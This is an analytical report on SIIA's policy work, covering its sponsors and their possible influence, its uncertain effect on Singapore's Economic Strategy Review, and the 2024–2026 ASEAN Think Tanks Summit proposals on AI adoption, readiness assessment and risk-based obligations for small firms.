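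Lim (2026), in *Engagement, regulation and connectivity can keep Singapore competitive*, explained that multinationals can tell the government how AI is changing their workforces, and that the government can use this information to design apprenticeships and training, especially for young people and new graduates. There is a good case for this, because if AI takes over the simple tasks on which graduates used to learn a job, companies have less reason to hire beginners, and apprenticeships could give graduates another way in.

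The companies are an imperfect source. An executive who plans to cut junior jobs may not want to tell a ministry, and companies have an interest in state-funded training. Small and medium-sized firms employ about 70% of Singapore's workers, and a bank with its own AI team can't say much about what a family-run supplier needs.

SIIA expected opportunities to place AI data centres outside Singapore, in the special economic zone shared with Johor, in Indonesia's nearby Batam, Bintan and Karimun islands, in Sumatra and in industrial parks with links to Singapore. This continues the 2023 argument about land and energy. Singapore would supply capital and partnerships, while its neighbours would supply the sites and have to find the power and water, so they may want a larger share of the better-paid work in return.

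### Whether the government review used the recommendations

SIIA published its report too late to influence the Economic Strategy Review, so any influence SIIA had came through the private roundtables. The review's committees began work in August 2025 and gave a midterm update in January 2026 (The Star, *Singapore rolls out seven strategies to secure growth, good jobs*, 2026). They presented 32 final recommendations on 13 May and released a fuller version on 24 June (Oh, *Singapore releases Economic Strategy Review Final Report, with more detailed proposals*, 2026). SIIA's report came out almost six weeks later.

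SIIA's proposals on AI adoption and work-based learning overlap with the government's Economic Strategy Review. Rajah & Tann's *Economic Strategy Review Committees Release Final Report to Secure Growth, Create Jobs* summarises the government's plan for AI. Singapore would become a place where companies develop, test and use practical AI products, and would not compete to build the most advanced models or host the largest infrastructure. Leading firms based there would get tailored support, and small firms would get simpler ways to adopt AI. The Online Citizen's *Singapore unveils 32 Economic Strategy Review recommendations for growth and jobs* (2026) also mentions "career bridges" for workers whose jobs are at risk.

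But almost anyone who advised Singapore on its economy in 2026 would have mentioned AI and skills. The committees consulted more than 7,700 people and organisations, and Balakrishnan had already argued for rapid AI adoption at SIIA's 2025 Forum, around the time the committees started work. SIIA says only that it shared insights with Committee 1 and does not claim credit for any of the 32 recommendations. If the government later took up a more distinctive idea, such as rules for fractional employment, that would be better evidence of SIIA's influence. The roundtables gave companies access to the review, but their effect on its contents is not yet known.

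### Who paid for the reports and the Forum

SIIA names its sponsors openly, though not the amounts they gave. Several of them also appear in the reports or on the Forum's panels.

| Publication or event | Funders | Funders that also appear as examples or speakers |
|---|---|---|
| "Charting ASEAN's Digital Future" (2022) | Huawei, Amazon Web Services, Google, Hinrich Foundation, SAP | Google and Huawei spoke at the 2021 Forum |
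| "Building a Digital-Green ASEAN" (2023) | IMDA, Equinix, Huawei, Microsoft, Tata Consultancy Services | IMDA, Equinix, Huawei and Microsoft are examples in the text |
| "Tested Through Turmoil" (2026) | Evonik, Equinix | Evonik spoke at the 2026 Forum |
| 18th ASEAN and Asia Forum (2026) | Equinix, Grab, Moody's Ratings, Sembcorp, Swift, Temasek | Moody's, Sembcorp and Swift spoke on panels |

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the Singapore government's telecoms and media regulator, was a key sponsor of the 2023 report and took part in the research. It also co-organised Asia Tech x Singapore, the technology conference where SIIA launched both digital reports. Wau and Kong write favourably about IMDA's standards for greener data centres and its help for small firms. Both may well deserve the praise, but SIIA would have found it awkward to criticise them. Temasek, a donor to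 the Forum, is Singapore's state investment company, so public money reaches SIIA's work through more than one body.

The 2023 report also presents its corporate examples favourably. It features Equinix for its fuel cells, cooling system and work with suppliers. Wau and Kong's source for the cooling system is an Equinix advertorial on CNA's website. They write that Equinix had "made progress" towards signing up 66% of its suppliers, measured by emissions, to climate targets by 2025. The figure for 2022 was 17%, which could also be described as well behind. Companies that did not sponsor the report, such as Schneider Electric and Stripe, also appear in it.

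Both digital reports came with a disclaimer. Wau and Kong state that the views are their own and do not necessarily reflect those of the sponsors or other contributors. Hinrich Foundation's *Charting ASEAN's digital future* (2022) states that the authors are solely responsible for the earlier report. Such disclaimers mainly spare the sponsors from having to defend every line. They do not show whether a sponsor suggested a topic or supplied an example.

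Many of SIIA's conclusions suit its funders. Cloud companies gain when data can cross borders. Huawei, which the United States has tried to shut out of many markets, gains if ASEAN refuses to choose between American and Chinese technology. Wau warned against such a choice when SIIA launched the 2022 report. Equinix already has data centres in Singapore and Johor, where SIIA sees room for more. But Singapore's government holds all of these positions too, and many economists favour open data flows without being paid to. Wau and Kong also called for stricter efficiency standards for data centres, which would cost operators money, although large operators like Equinix could meet them more easily than smaller competitors.

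## The ASEAN Think Tanks Summit and AI for small firms

Companies help fund the Forum and SIIA's reports, but the named funders of the first two ASEAN Think Tanks Summits were governments. SIIA organises the Summit in Jakarta on behalf of ASEAN-ISIS, the regional network of policy institutes, with support from the ASEAN Secretariat, the bloc's permanent staff. Germany's foreign office helped fund the first Summit, on 10 September 2024, through the development agency GIZ, according to an ASEAN release (2024). SIIA's *2nd ASEAN Think Tank Summit* (2025) lists Germany again among the funders of the second, on 2 October 2025, along with Australia's mission to ASEAN, the Swiss embassy, and Singapore's ministries of foreign affairs and of sustainability and the environment.

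Almost 100 people attended each of these two meetings. They came from ASEAN's member states and from its dialogue partners, the outside countries with formal ties to the bloc. The Summit covers five or six subjects each year, and one has always been digital. It was digital integration in 2024, online scams in 2025 and the use of AI by small firms in 2026.

### Digital integration in 2024 and online scams in 2025

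The 2024 digital panel had speakers from institutes in Singapore, Cambodia, Laos and the Philippines. They discussed how to digitalise supply chains, what DEFA could do for trade between members, and where the region would find skilled workers. Lili Yan Ing, an economist at the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia (ERIA), co-moderated the panel. According to ERIA's *Inaugural ASEAN Think Tanks Summit 2024* (2024), the main recommendations included compatible cybercrime laws; digital infrastructure shared across borders, partly to help small firms; and regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets companies test a product under supervision with some rules relaxed.

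The panel discussed AI mainly in terms of skills. It noted rising demand for people who can write prompts and said the public needed to understand AI-generated content. Most of the recommendations were general.

The 2025 panel had a narrower subject. The Tech for Good Institute, the Singapore think tank that had agreed with SIIA's 2022 report, led the Summit's digital working group and presented a paper on scams. Its *Building Digital Trust and Resilience for an Inclusive Digital Economy* (2025) cites an estimate that scams cost the region about US$23.6 billion in 2024. One country's police can do little about many of these cases because the scammer, the website's server and the victim may all be in different countries, and the money may pass through several more.

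The speakers therefore wanted ASEAN to share information about scams in real time. They also proposed joint exercises in which police and regulators would practise coordinating arrests, recovering stolen money and supporting victims. They named existing bodies that could do some of this work, including ASEAN's working group on online scams and ASEANAPOL, the network of the region's police forces. This makes the 2025 proposals easier to check than those of 2024, because an outsider can ask whether ASEANAPOL held such an exercise. In June 2025, ASEAN had already issued guidelines against punishing people whom traffickers had forced to work in scam centres.

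### The focus group of August 2026

The third Summit took place behind closed doors on 14 and 15 September 2026. SIIA's *[Closed Door] 3rd ASEAN Think Tanks Summit (ATTS)* lists "Inclusive AI Adoption among SMEs" as one of six issues on the agenda, alongside energy, sustainability, peace, transnational security, and ASEAN's central role in regional diplomacy. ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, opened the meeting to an audience of more than 150 diplomats, policymakers and researchers. *ASEAN risks irrelevance as sub-groupings grow, Sec-Gen Kao warns* (Baharudin, 2026) reports his main warning, that ASEAN could lose influence as countries form smaller security groupings. On AI, he said that ASEAN had to make sure the benefits were widely shared.

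Much of the preparation on AI happened a month earlier, at an online focus group that the Tech for Good Institute held on 12 August. Grab provided the institute's initial funding, according to the Asian Development Bank's *Tech for Good Institute*. Academics, consultants and others represented Singapore, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Laos and Timor-Leste. They included Laurence Liew of AI Singapore, a national research and training programme, and Matthias Tietz of the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. Indonesia, the region's largest economy, was not represented. The institute's *Building the AI Capabilities Southeast Asia’s SMEs Need to Stay Competitive* (2026) summarises the discussion under three priorities.

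The first is to redesign whole business processes. Most small firms use AI for single tasks such as writing advertisements, and the group thought this gave them no lasting advantage. A furniture wholesaler might use a chatbot to write product descriptions and save an hour a week. If it also connected its orders, stock records, invoices and deliveries, and let software handle the routine steps, it could serve more customers with the same staff. The institute cites a four-day process that AI cut to 30 minutes, but does not name the firm or the process.

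Some evidence from Singapore supports this. Kirti Pathania of the consultancy InspireXT, who took part in the focus group, published *How AI Levels the Playing Field for Small Businesses* on the institute's website the same month. It cites a survey by Singapore's manpower ministry in which only 3% of enterprises had integrated AI into their workflows, although many more had begun to use it. But the institute goes too far when it writes that real financial return comes "only" from transforming entire operations. A shop owner who saves several hours a week on translation benefits at little cost. A full redesign costs more and can disrupt the business if it fails, and small firms have less money to absorb a failure.

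The second priority is to assess a firm's readiness before training it. A restaurant, a manufacturer and a technology company should not all take the same AI course. Vietnam plans to give at least 500,000 small and medium-sized firms assessments, consulting and training by 2030, and to help at least 300,000 of them adopt digital platforms and AI. Thailand's government shares the cost for small craft and cultural businesses that want to use generative AI.

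In Cambodia, nearly 60% of small and medium-sized manufacturers have no core digital business systems and rely heavily on paper, according to a study cited by ADB. A workshop that keeps its sales records in a notebook would need basic accounting or stock software before a course on AI forecasting could be of much use.

The group acknowledged that no widely used index measures how ready small firms are for AI. Without one, governments have no common basis for deciding where to send help. Vietnam can design its own assessment, but nobody could easily compare its results with Thailand's or tell whether a regional programme had reached the firms that most needed it. The choice of assessor also matters, because a software seller has an incentive to find that firms are ready to buy software.

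### Matching obligations to the risk

The third priority is that a firm's obligations should depend on how it uses AI, not on how many people it employs. Suppose a restaurant and a cleaning company each have ten employees. The restaurant uses AI to write its menu, and the cleaning company uses AI to decide which job applicants to interview. If the restaurant's software describes a soup badly, the owner can correct it, and customers lose very little. If the cleaning company's software marks down older applicants or people from a certain ethnic group, those applicants lose the chance of a job and may never find out why.

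A rule based on size would treat the two firms alike. If it exempted small firms, the applicants would have no protection, and if it covered small firms, the restaurant would have to do paperwork for a menu. Under a rule based on risk, the restaurant would need to do little more than read the text before printing it. The cleaning company might have to test the software for discrimination, tell applicants about it, keep records and have a person review rejections. The restaurant would face stricter requirements if it also let AI list the allergens in each dish, because a mistake could put a customer in hospital.

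The idea is sound but not new. The ASEAN AI Guide already ties human oversight to risk, and the focus group called it a good starting point. The European Union's AI Act also sets duties by risk and treats software for screening job applicants as high-risk. The group's more practical additions were simpler templates for the documents a firm should keep and a sandbox that small firms could use more easily.

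A small firm may be unable to carry out the heavier duties alone. The cleaning company probably bought its hiring software and cannot see how it ranks people. It can review individual decisions, but with only a few dozen applicants a year it could hardly detect a pattern of discrimination. The developer may have data from thousands of customers, so it could test for one much more easily. A workable rule would have to divide the duties between the company and the developer, but the institute's summary does not cover this.

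The participants also discussed certifying AI tools or publishing a list of trusted ones. Either could help the cleaning company choose its software, as could the labels Teo had proposed in Jakarta in June, but only with independent testing.

### Evidence on trust, partners and skills

The case for certification depends partly on the institute's claim that low trust is "the strongest predictor" of whether a firm has yet to adopt AI, but the institute cites no study. To support the claim, researchers would need to measure trust, cost, skills, internet access and size across many firms, then compare how well each factor predicted adoption. The participants' experience makes it plausible that trust matters, since small firms often ask what happens to their data and who is responsible for wrong output, but it cannot show that trust matters more than the other factors.

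Other figures suggest different obstacles. In the manpower ministry's survey, 23.9% of firms with fewer than 25 employees had begun to use AI, compared with 76.4% of those with more than 500. Larger firms have more money and specialist staff, which could account for much of that difference. At an earlier discussion, on 13 April 2026, the institute reported that half of the small and medium-sized firms not using AI named a lack of skills as their main barrier. The reason a firm gives may not be the best statistical predictor of whether it uses AI, so this doesn't disprove the claim about trust. But a government with a limited budget would want to know whether to spend it on courses or on certification.

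The institute held the April discussion with the Philippine chapter of the ASEAN Business Advisory Council, which represents companies in the bloc's economic work. According to Tech for Good Institute's *Charting the Future* (2026), the discussion was part of a larger study with LinkedIn and was meant to inform a policy paper on AI skills. Participants discussed shared training platforms and ways for countries to recognise each other's qualifications, possibly through DEFA. LinkedIn has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells online courses and recruitment services. Participants warned about companies using training to promote their own products, and wanted courses not tied to one seller.

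The institute reports that projects with outside partners are about twice as likely to lead to adoption as projects that firms run alone, and attributes this only to "research shared" at the August focus group. The figure probably comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's *State of AI in Business* report, which Pathania's article cites for nearly the same figure, though the institute does not confirm this.

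Pathania compares external partnerships with "internal builds", meaning AI systems that a company develops itself. The institute's summary instead compares them with projects "run alone", which could include a shop owner subscribing to a ready-made tool. Few small firms could build their own system, so a comparison with companies that did is little help in deciding whether to hire a consultant. Companies that hire partners may also have larger budgets or clearer plans, which would improve their chances anyway. Pathania's employer sells technology advice, which is another reason to look for independent evidence before spending public money on such partnerships.

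Estimates of small firms' share of employment in ASEAN vary. The August summary says micro, small and medium-sized firms account for 85%, while the April summary gives 67% for small and medium-sized firms. Pathania gives a range of 50% to 85%, depending on the country. The August figure may therefore be the top of a national range that someone mistook for a regional average. Small firms employ many people by any of these estimates, but the error would matter if officials used the figure to estimate the cost of a programme.

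Grab has an interest in this subject too, because many small businesses sell through its app. The April summary reports favourably that more than three-quarters of small firms already use AI-enabled tools on digital platforms. But the institute also published Pathania's warning that large online travel agents had forced some local agencies to close and reduced the profits of others.

### From the focus group to ASEAN's leaders

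In August, SIIA (2026) described how the focus group's recommendations were supposed to reach ASEAN's governments:

1. The focus group would pass its recommendations to the Summit in September.
2. The think tanks at the Summit would discuss them further.
3. The results would contribute to a policy memorandum.
4. The memorandum would go to the ASEAN Secretariat and the Permanent Representatives, the ambassadors whom member states send to ASEAN in Jakarta.
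5. They would consider it before the leaders met in November.

The Summit's agenda confirms that AI for small firms reached the second step. SIIA published its media release on 14 September, the first of the two days, before the participants had finished. The memorandum also had to cover other subjects. For example, SIIA held a separate focus group on energy security, and a policy paper with ERIA was to feed into the same document. SIIA's August account describes the plan for the memorandum, but does not show which of the three priorities remained after the September discussions.

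The leaders met in Manila from 15 to 17 November 2026. They discussed energy security, food security and economic cooperation, among other topics, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026). President Marcos also handed the newly signed DEFA to Kao. Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026) reports closing remarks on peace, economic integration and Singapore's plans as the next chair. Neither report mentions AI training, readiness assessments or risk-based obligations for small firms. Virata (2026), in *DEFA, power grid cited as ASEAN chairship milestones*, also singles out digital trade and energy, including a planned undersea electricity link between Sabah in Malaysia and Mindanao in the Philippines.

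The proposals do not reappear in these reports of the leaders' meeting, but this is weak evidence that the leaders ignored them, because news agencies report only a few results. Marcos counted over 100 outcomes from the Philippines' year as chair (Sarabia, 2026, *Marcos hails Philippines’ ASEAN chairship, highlights over 100 outcomes*), and a paragraph on AI for small firms could easily be among them.

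Such a paragraph would still not prove that the Summit had any influence. On 17 June, eight weeks before the focus group, Teo said that Singapore would build on Philippine efforts to spread AI among small firms (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). The Business Advisory Council also had its own plans to relaunch its mentoring programme for small firms with a strong focus on AI, and to turn findings from its work with the Tech for Good Institute into recommendations for ASEAN, as Romero wrote in June in *Building AI-Ready MSMEs Through Public-Private Collaboration*. The institute had also briefed the council on inclusive AI in January (Tech for Good Institute, 2026, *Leveraging Inclusive AI Growth Through Innovation*).

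The same ideas could therefore have reached ASEAN through Singapore's government, the Philippine government, the business council or the Summit, and some people were involved in more than one of these. A general promise of "inclusive AI adoption" could have come from any of them. A regional index of small firms' readiness, or document templates added to the ASEAN AI Guide, would be easier to trace to the focus group, especially if the officials responsible cited the memorandum.
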